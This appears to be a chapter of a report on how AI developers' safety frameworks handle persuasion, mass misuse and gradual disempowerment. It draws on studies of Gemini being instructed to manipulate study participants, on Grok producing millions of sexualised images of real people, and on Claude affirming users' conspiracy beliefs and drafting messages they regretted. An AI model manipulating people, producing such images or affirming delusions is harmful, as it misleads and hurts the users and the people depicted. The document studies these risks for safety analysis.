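OpenAI argued in the new framework, in a passage Zvi quotes, that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its contribution, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops technical standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California. It added that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm, but did not specify in that passage which of the five it failed.

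As a result, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, OpenAI would stop assessing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI still trains its models to follow the Model Spec before release, but it can only investigate misuse afterwards.

### What Google's threshold requires

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced Google's critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm.

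"Systematically and substantially" presumably means the model can change many people's minds reliably and by a large amount. One user following a chatbot's bad advice would not meet that standard. Google gives no figure for either word.

High-stakes contexts are those where a changed belief or decision could do serious damage. The framework doesn't list them, but Google's researchers have run tests in public policy, finance and health. The belief or decision must also change during interactions with the model, so the definition seems to exclude a model that writes thousands of fake posts for someone else to publish. OpenAI's old category, by contrast, covered such static content as well as conversation.

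The last element, additional expected harm on a severe scale, also appears in Google's weapons and cyber thresholds. Google has a lower, tracked level for chemical and biological weapons but not for manipulation, so a model that could cause significant but not severe harm through manipulation would not meet any threshold. In April 2026, Google still called the manipulation threshold exploratory.

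For a model that reaches this level, Google recommends the same protection of model weights as for its weapons and cyber levels, which is RAND's second security level with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. Google doesn't recommend stronger protection because, it says, the harm would happen more slowly and society can defend itself. If a thief used a stolen model to mislead voters, for example, online platforms might have weeks to find and close the accounts involved, provided someone noticed the deception.

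Google and OpenAI both rely on society's defences against persuasion, but Google used them only to decide how much security to recommend, while OpenAI used them as a reason to take the risk off its list.

### Google's experiments on manipulation

Google published its main evidence in March 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

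Participants first gave their view of a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they told it not to deceive people or invent information. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to spend some of their bonus payment in line with that view.

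The percentages below come from the study's counts. The percentages for changed views include only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
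| Donated bonus to a political cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested bonus in the chosen strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Spent bonus on a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective in finance, where it changed both people's opinions and how they used real money. In public policy, it changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but the small increase in donations could be due to chance. It did worst on health. Without instructions to manipulate, it was no better than the cards at getting people to switch supplements. The cards may have been unusually convincing in that experiment because they looked like customer reviews.

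Outside health, telling the model to manipulate people made little difference to how persuasive it was. In the policy experiments, it used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to and 8.8 per cent when not, but changed about as many minds either way. Conversations in which it appealed to fear or guilt were, if anything, less persuasive. Those in which it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more persuasive, but these correlations do not prove that the tactics caused the difference.

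These results make it harder to test for manipulation without large human studies. If manipulative tactics predicted success, a company could count them automatically instead of recruiting thousands of volunteers. The counts are also rough because another AI model made them, and it agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, while rational persuasion uses facts and sound arguments. But they count every change of mind as a success, however the model caused it. Someone who switched funds after a conversation with Gemini may have been tricked, or may have come to understand the investment better. The study is therefore better evidence that the model can persuade people than that it can manipulate them.

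Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tested a model only on Americans could misjudge its effects elsewhere.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

Google's comparison with cards doesn't show whether a model is more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

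In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
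|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid by the researchers for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still lost to the AI, and no individual persuader scored above its average in the first two experiments.

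The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and AI models, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

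Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was misinforming them.

The most effective method in these experiments might not count as manipulation under Google's category. If an AI model changes someone's mind with 37 accurate claims, it has used rational persuasion under the definition that Google's researchers adopted, even if it left out everything on the other side. OpenAI's 2023 category would have covered it, because OpenAI measured how persuasive the content was, whatever method the model used.

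The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who answered the follow-up about policies, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations.

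### From changed opinions to large-scale harm

Both studies measure persuasion well, but neither measures large-scale harm. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause participants serious harm, so they used invented funds and supplements and small sums of money. They also studied one person at a time and did not test whether someone could use a model to produce material for an influence campaign. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's King (2026) warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

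Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to Google's baseline of a world without generative AI, because that world would still have canvassers and debaters. But moving someone's view of a policy by 13 points is not harmful in itself, and giving to Save the Children is usually good. To estimate harm, a developer would also need to know how many people a persuader could reach, how often it could talk to them, how opponents would reply, and what people would do as a result.

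If a campaign persuaded a million voters to have such a conversation and one in a hundred voted differently as a result, 10,000 votes would change. That is enough to decide a close race but not most national elections. Nobody knows whether one in a hundred is realistic, because the experiments measured agreement with policies, not votes.

Reaching a million people would also be difficult. The participants were paid volunteers, and few voters would spend 14 minutes reading political arguments from a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive the message is. But hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so whoever controls a popular chatbot already has an audience.

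Neither study tested repeated conversations, whose effect is perhaps the most important unknown. An effect that shrinks from 12.9 points to 1.9 isn't very alarming if the conversation happens once. If people talk to the same model every day, the effect might persist or grow, or they might get tired of its arguments.

### Should OpenAI have kept the category?

Zvi objected strongly to the removal, noting that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a Research Category. He agreed that society should deal with much of the problem, but thought no social response could cope with a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. He suspected that persuasion had not met OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought the requirement missed the danger, because people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the damage, and a sufficiently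 persuasive model might even convince them that it was not persuasive.

The 2026 results give little evidence that current models are close to that point. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, so slightly more than half still did not. Most of the effect on opinions then wore off without anyone trying to reverse it. However, Zvi was mainly worried about future models and argued that a company should start testing for a risk long before it becomes serious.

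The experiments also cast doubt on OpenAI's social remedies. A record of where content came from can help people recognise a fake video, but it doesn't help someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Training human advocates did not make them as persuasive as AI, and audiences were poor at spotting false claims. Social defences may still work, for example if platforms verify their users' identities or if rival campaigns cancel each other out.

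People can't reliably screen out falsehoods for themselves, so more of the responsibility falls on the companies that train and deploy the models. This supports OpenAI's rules on honesty and political use as much as it supports making persuasion a risk category. But OpenAI cannot know whether those rules are adequate unless it measures how persuasive its models are.

Other critics worried about the timing and about vulnerable people. Goldman and Kahn quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people who know little about AI. Hackenburg and colleagues studied only adults, but found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was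 larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4.

An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought OpenAI's terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, which he considered hard to test for before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. The 2026 studies partly support his view. Hackenburg and colleagues took about seven months to run their experiments, and OpenAI now releases models much more often than that. A smaller study could still show whether a new model was far more persuasive than the last one, and counting the claims in the model's messages might give an early warning.

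Hackenburg and colleagues included two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, in their experiments. If OpenAI had kept its 2023 scale, it would now have trouble rating a model that beats champion debaters. Such a model is well beyond the "typical" person in the definition of Medium, but winning private arguments doesn't make it the country-wide change agent in the definition of High. If OpenAI had rated it High, the old rules would have barred its release until safeguards brought the rating down. Shorter, slower replies might have been one such safeguard, though they would also have made the model less useful for everything else.

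Nobody has shown that today's models can cause severe harm through persuasion, so restrictions like those on a model that can help make biological weapons aren't justified. But that is a poor reason to leave persuasion out of a framework altogether, and European rules call for developers to assess harmful manipulation anyway. Persuasion seems to belong among OpenAI's Research Categories, with nuclear weapons and autonomous replication. OpenAI would then have to study the questions the experiments left open, including the effect of repeated conversations, but wouldn't have to hold back a release.

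## Fraud, abusive imagery and other misuse at scale

OpenAI handles persuasion mainly through rules for its products. Developers treat most everyday misuse of AI the same way, covering common harms such as fraud, sexual images of real people and influence campaigns in their usage policies and reserving their safety frameworks for rare catastrophes. A single case of such misuse is usually small by a framework's standards, but there may be millions of cases.

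### What frameworks and usage policies can do

OpenAI's arrangements show the practical difference.

| | Safety framework | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts action | A model's abilities reach a threshold | Someone breaks a rule or tries to |
| Tests before release | Required for every Tracked Category | At the company's discretion |
| What the company publishes | Findings with each frontier model | Selected cases of misuse |
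| Power over a release | The company must hold a model back until its safeguards are good enough | No fixed trigger for delay, though the company can block requests, restrict features and ban customers |

OpenAI tests for some everyday harms before release, but its framework sets no risk threshold for them, so its leaders can weigh a bad result against the benefits of releasing on time.

Usage policies apply to every model, however weak, and a company can change a filter or ban a customer within hours. They also suit harms that depend more on a product's design than on the model's ability. An image tool doesn't have to be especially advanced to make a fake nude from a photo of someone, so such a tool might never reach a threshold for frontier capabilities.

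Harm to vulnerable users fits neither approach well. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal person to self-harm, that person has broken no rule, and banning customers will not help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, describes a growing number of lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides.

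### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to alter photos of real women and children. Many asked it to remove the person's clothes. Grok posted the results publicly from its own account.

Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many were sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the total on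 which CCDH based its estimate.

| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | A random sample of 20,000 |
| What the estimate covers | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women and children |
| Share of all images | At least 41% | 65% |
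| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

CCDH also estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children, by scaling up from the 101 it found in its sample. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and misclassified images would add further error. The estimate can't establish a minimum number of child sexual abuse images, although Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats it as one. CCDH counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so some of the 23,000 may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. For the same reason, its total of 3 million doesn't show how many people had their pictures altered without consent.

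Even the lower estimate far exceeds the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted at its peak in 2023. Similar tools existed before Grok, but the online harassment experts cited by Conger and colleagues considered the public spread and scale of the images on X unique.

X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, it said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account on X for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Grok then left most requests for bikini pictures unanswered but still produced pictures of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. When Conger and colleagues published their article on 22 January, people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website.

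### What xAI's framework covered

xAI had a safety framework throughout this period. At the start, the company was using a *Risk Management Framework* that xAI (2025) had last updated in August. It covered malicious use and loss of control. On 30 December, the day before Musk's post, xAI (2025) updated the document and renamed it the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, with the same two categories.

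The December version of xAI's framework reserved heightened safeguards for requests that might lead to large-scale violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, although "malicious use" could easily include making a fake nude image of a stranger. For other crimes, xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy", under which it trained its public models to decline requests that showed clear criminal intent and risked severe harm to others. That policy arguably covered sexual images of children, but the framework set no test or threshold for them.

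The framework had only two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Neither limit covered editing photos to make people appear naked.

xAI also presented Grok's public role on X as a safety advantage, because the company could watch how people used the model while "observing and rapidly responding" to risks. In January, the public setting did make the problem visible, but it also spread the images. By CCDH's count, Grok made about 190 sexualised images a minute, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported. At that rate, a company that responded within a single day would still have been too late for more than 270,000 images.

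In June 2026, xAI (2026) issued a new version of its safety framework with four main risk domains: CBRN weapons, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company said it might also assess other risks and mentioned possible harm to fundamental rights. But it did not add a domain for abusive imagery, even though that was the best-documented large-scale misuse of its model.

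Adding a new risk domain to xAI's framework might have changed little by itself. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that linked a breached threshold to a release decision. It also gave xAI separate grades for "Current Harms" (F) and "Safety Frameworks" (D).

### How regulators responded

Regulators in several countries opened investigations within weeks, but most of their powers applied only after the images had spread. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, began investigating X in January. By October, it had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app because the Online Safety Act has gaps in how it covers chatbots. Ofcom instead talked to the company, which agreed to restrict images of real people in revealing clothes and later blocked UK users from making pornography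 with Grok.

Canada's privacy watchdog concluded in June that Grok had broken privacy law by enabling deepfake images (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*). In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, by then the parent of both X and xAI, and its affiliates. The states accuse the companies of letting Grok produce abuse material despite promised safety measures (Puri, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*). The company says it has strengthened its protections, blocks requests that break its rules and passes information to the police.

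Virginia is suing SpaceX over sexualized deepfakes and seeking up to $2,500 for each violation of its consumer protection law, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Два штата США подали в суд на SpaceX из-за сексуализированных дипфейков* (2026). The total will depend on how many violations the court finds. The maximum penalty would be $250 million if the court counted 100,000 images separately, but only $25,000 if it counted ten misleading statements about safety.

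European law came closest to requiring a check before release. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features, including whether it had sent the Commission a risk assessment before deploying them. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports under the Act did not mention Grok. One report also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A legal duty to assess risks can therefore have the same weakness as a voluntary framework if the company decides what to include.

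The EU has since banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### What companies catch after release

Researchers could count the Grok images because Grok posted them in public. Most misuse happens in private conversations, where only the developer can see it. xAI made this point in its December framework, noting that social networks can rely on users to report abuse, but AI companies often can't.

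OpenAI and Anthropic therefore investigate suspicious accounts themselves and publish some of what they find. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing these reports in February 2024, all of which had broken its rules. An Anthropic report from August 2025 described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The Future of Life Institute counts OpenAI's regular reports among the company's strengths.

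These reports show how criminals actually use AI, which developers can only guess at when they test a model before release. They are much less useful for judging how common misuse is, because the companies choose which cases to publish and don't know how many they missed. If a company reported twice as many cases as the year before, misuse might have doubled, or its investigators might have become better at finding it. The attack on the 17 organisations also shows the main limit of this approach, since Anthropic banned the attacker only after the thefts.

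### When do many small frauds become a severe harm?

OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm, far more than any single scam causes. Whether fraud as a whole reaches that level depends on how much of it AI causes and how a company adds up the losses.

In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints reporting $16.6 billion in losses, mostly from fraud. The average loss was about $19,000 per complaint. Nobody knows what share is due to AI, so the table below assumes 10 per cent. This share should include only losses that would not have happened without AI. If a criminal uses a chatbot to polish an email but would have fooled the victim without it, the loss should not be counted.

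The FBI's figure leaves out unreported losses and most losses outside the United States. The last column is therefore based on assumed worldwide losses 20 times as large, a multiple chosen purely for illustration.

| How a company counts the harm due to AI | Based on losses reported to the FBI | Based on losses 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| One average case | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| One model for a year, if five models contribute equally | $0.33 billion | $6.6 billion |
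| All models for a year | $1.7 billion | $33 billion |
| All models for five years | $8.3 billion | $166 billion |

Only the last figure exceeds $100 billion, the lowest amount that could reasonably count as "hundreds of billions". If AI caused half of all fraud instead of a tenth, the worldwide total would exceed $100 billion within a year. The worldwide total of $33 billion would already meet the Frontier Model Forum's lower standard of tens of billions of dollars.

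If fraud is counted per model, a developer that replaced its model every six months instead of every year would halve the amount attributed to each model, even though just as many people lost money. Counting total losses across all developers avoids this problem but makes it hard to say who should act. If five developers' models each caused a fifth of the losses, one developer could stop releasing models and criminals might switch to the other four.

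California's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes in its December framework, has a much lower financial limit of $1 billion. It includes theft by false pretences if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight. But the damage has to come from a single incident. The $1.7 billion in the table would exceed the limit only if an assessor treated a year of unrelated scams as one incident, which seems hard to justify. A single automated campaign against a million people would more plausibly count as one.

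### Should large cumulative harms have thresholds?

The argument for thresholds is that victims are no better off when a company treats the harm as many small incidents. If a million people each lose $19,000, the total is $19 billion, the same as in a single disaster of that size. Release is also a developer's last chance to prevent all of the harm at once. After that, it can only respond to misuse it notices.

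The Grok images also show that everyday harms can be easier to measure than catastrophic ones. A tester could give the model photos of consenting adults, ask it to undress them and count how often it complied. Under OpenAI's five criteria, this risk would clearly be plausible and measurable. It might also be net new because of the scale, and irremediable because people can copy an image before anyone removes it. It would not meet the severity criterion, because OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and three million humiliating pictures count for little by that standard.

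A threshold for this kind of harm would have to account for how many people use the model. xAI's limit of one answer in 20 might be tolerable for rare questions about pathogens if other safeguards caught the rest. But if users made three million requests for sexual images of real people, the same rate would produce 150,000 images.

Companies can reply that faster tools suit reversible harms. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, a platform can delete a fake account, and a company can fix a misjudged spam filter the next day, but none of them can undo an epidemic. Developers also face so many kinds of minor misuse that a formal threshold for each would slow every release and distract the people who work on weapons and cyberattack risks.

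This reply is convincing for spam and for some fraud. It is much weaker for sexual images, partly because the tools that were meant to work fast did not work very fast. According to iXBT, CCDH found that nearly 30 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still available in posts a week after it identified them. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) notes that Reuters found Grok kept sexualising pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. The reply also fails for suicides, because death is irreversible.

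Companies should therefore consider whether they can undo the harm, not just whether each case is small. A developer could set a maximum failure rate for an image editor that works on photos of real people, and delay its release until it met that limit. The developer would not need the costly protections against theft that frameworks require for dangerous models, since a thief could find similar image tools elsewhere.

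### Cohere and NVIDIA's wider lists

Cohere and NVIDIA include some everyday harms, such as illegal discrimination, in their frameworks. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, NVIDIA's risk categories depend on a model's intended use and level of autonomy as well as its capabilities. This makes sense for discrimination, because a model can deny thousands of people work if it screens job applicants but could do little such damage if it only summarised weather reports.

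Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks show that a safety framework can cover more than catastrophes. Neither has capability thresholds, so they don't show that everyday harms can have strict thresholds. METR found conditions for stopping development in NVIDIA's framework, but none in either framework for stopping a deployment. Both frameworks name more kinds of harm than OpenAI's does, but they do less to determine when a company must hold a model back.

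## Structural risk and gradual disempowerment

AI could cause large-scale harm without anyone misusing it or any model malfunctioning, by changing the incentives of companies, governments and individuals. Researchers call this structural risk. One example is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles.

### What makes a risk structural

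In 2019, people usually divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its designers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division draws attention only to the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

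Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural risks by imagining that one person or organisation had behaved differently. If a terrorist gave up or an engineer took more care, the risk of misuse or an accident might fall a great deal, but a structural risk would stay about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

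For example, AI might make it much easier to find an enemy's missile submarines. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons to a surprise attack would then have a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would thus make nuclear war more likely without being used in the fighting.

Competition can also make AI itself less safe. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they worried an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The crash was an accident with structural causes, so accident risks and structural risks overlap.

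### How people could lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people's labour and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

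| Institution | Why it needs people now | How AI could reduce that need | Possible warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend their wages | AI does the work and makes more of the spending decisions | A growing AI share of national income; more spending by AI without supervision |
| Culture | People create ideas and pass them on | AI creates, selects and spreads ideas | Less popular content made by people; more close relationships with AI |
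| State | People pay taxes, run public services and serve in the army | AI generates the tax revenue and does much of the administration and policing | A larger role for AI in lawmaking, courts and security; elections with less effect on policy |

The next step in the argument is that AI weakens this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others, but AI might eventually do almost all mental work better and more cheaply than people. Companies that insisted on human decisions would then lose business to companies that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival countries. People might get little warning from wages. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

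Institutions that no longer need people may stop serving them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil revenue, whose governments can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might do the same. It might also have automated security forces, which would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence over different institutions could reinforce each other, although people usually expect one institution to correct another. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising. Even a sensible remedy may move the problem from one institution to another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a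 government that no longer needed their taxes.

In the milder outcome, people become richer but have less and less control over what happens. In the worst one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if nobody planned to seize power and no model misbehaved. Every AI system could do what its user asked, and a manager who replaced a slow department with a faster AI system would just be doing her job.

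### Why a capability threshold would miss it

A capability threshold is useful if a company can identify a dangerous model and make people safer by holding it back. A company can probably do neither in the case of gradual disempowerment. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for more than a century. If each new generation of models reduced this share by two percentage points, it would fall to 40 per cent after ten generations, but no single model would have caused a crisis.

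Tests before release would not reveal the problem either, because the effect depends on how many organisations adopt a model and what they do with it. The same model could help accountants in one company and replace them in another. The developer also has no misuser to ban and no sudden incident to investigate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a similar point and concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen downstream, as society absorbs AI.

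Holding back one release would also change little, because customers could switch to a rival's model, though a developer far ahead of its rivals might give society some extra time. The industry-wide limits on intelligence that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 could give society more time, because customers could not avoid them by switching supplier. But even under those limits, companies could keep replacing people with the models already allowed.

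A category for loss of control may not cover gradual disempowerment, although *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the two ideas as similar. Google's threshold for misalignment concerns a model that can get around human oversight, but people could lose influence to models that never try to do so. Gradual disempowerment would also do badly under OpenAI's five criteria because it is slow and hard to measure, although it might count as irremediable.

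In version 3.1 of its framework, Google says that the ability to automate AI research may heighten structural risks, along with misuse and misalignment, and that all three may become severe at its two critical capability levels for AI research. This makes some sense, because workers and governments would have less time to adapt if AI advanced faster.

But Google sets no separate threshold for structural risks. A model that replaced millions of office workers would not reach either research level unless it had also greatly accelerated AI research or could automate it. The safeguards Google suggests for those levels, such as monitoring, alignment training and limits on what a model can access, are meant for misuse and misalignment. They would do little for people who lost their jobs to a model that worked as intended.

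### What conversations with Claude show

Kulveit and colleagues rely mostly on economic reasoning and historical comparisons. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

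To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models analyse the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The researchers usually couldn't tell what happened to the user afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The numbers of conversations below are calculated from the published rates.

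| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | About 0.3% | 5,000 |

In some of the severe cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that government agents or relatives were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote complete messages to partners or family members. Some users sent these messages and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

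These cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs if the same rate applied. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because they could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. But errors by the rating model could make the figures too high. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000, it would produce 750 false cases, slightly more than the number in which users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

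The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Their share rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the trend. It may also reflect a change in who left ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss their problems.

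Users rated these conversations more positively than average, at least when they showed no sign of regret. This is a small example of how a structural problem could arise, since a company that trained its model to please users might unintentionally make it more disempowering. However, Sharma and colleagues found weaker evidence of this when they tested a preference model, a system that scores possible answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, the preference model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such replies.

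The study provides little evidence about whether society as a whole will lose control of its institutions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of disempowerment they measured. Their results by topic illustrate the difference. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Software development made up about 40 per cent of all conversations, and the figure there was less than 1 per cent, but programmers could still lose their jobs to a model that had never misled anyone.

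Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible connection. People who work with AI and let it make too many of the value judgments may still outcompete people who work alone. Important work could then drift away from what people care about before AI replaces anyone. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The study is also not an independent check on the larger argument, because two of its four authors helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two worked at Anthropic.

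### Would people really lose control?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is a serious weakness if the loss of influence would itself disrupt progress. Mass unemployment could lead to riots, bans on AI or a collapse in consumer spending, and developers need customers, electricity and political permission to build larger systems.

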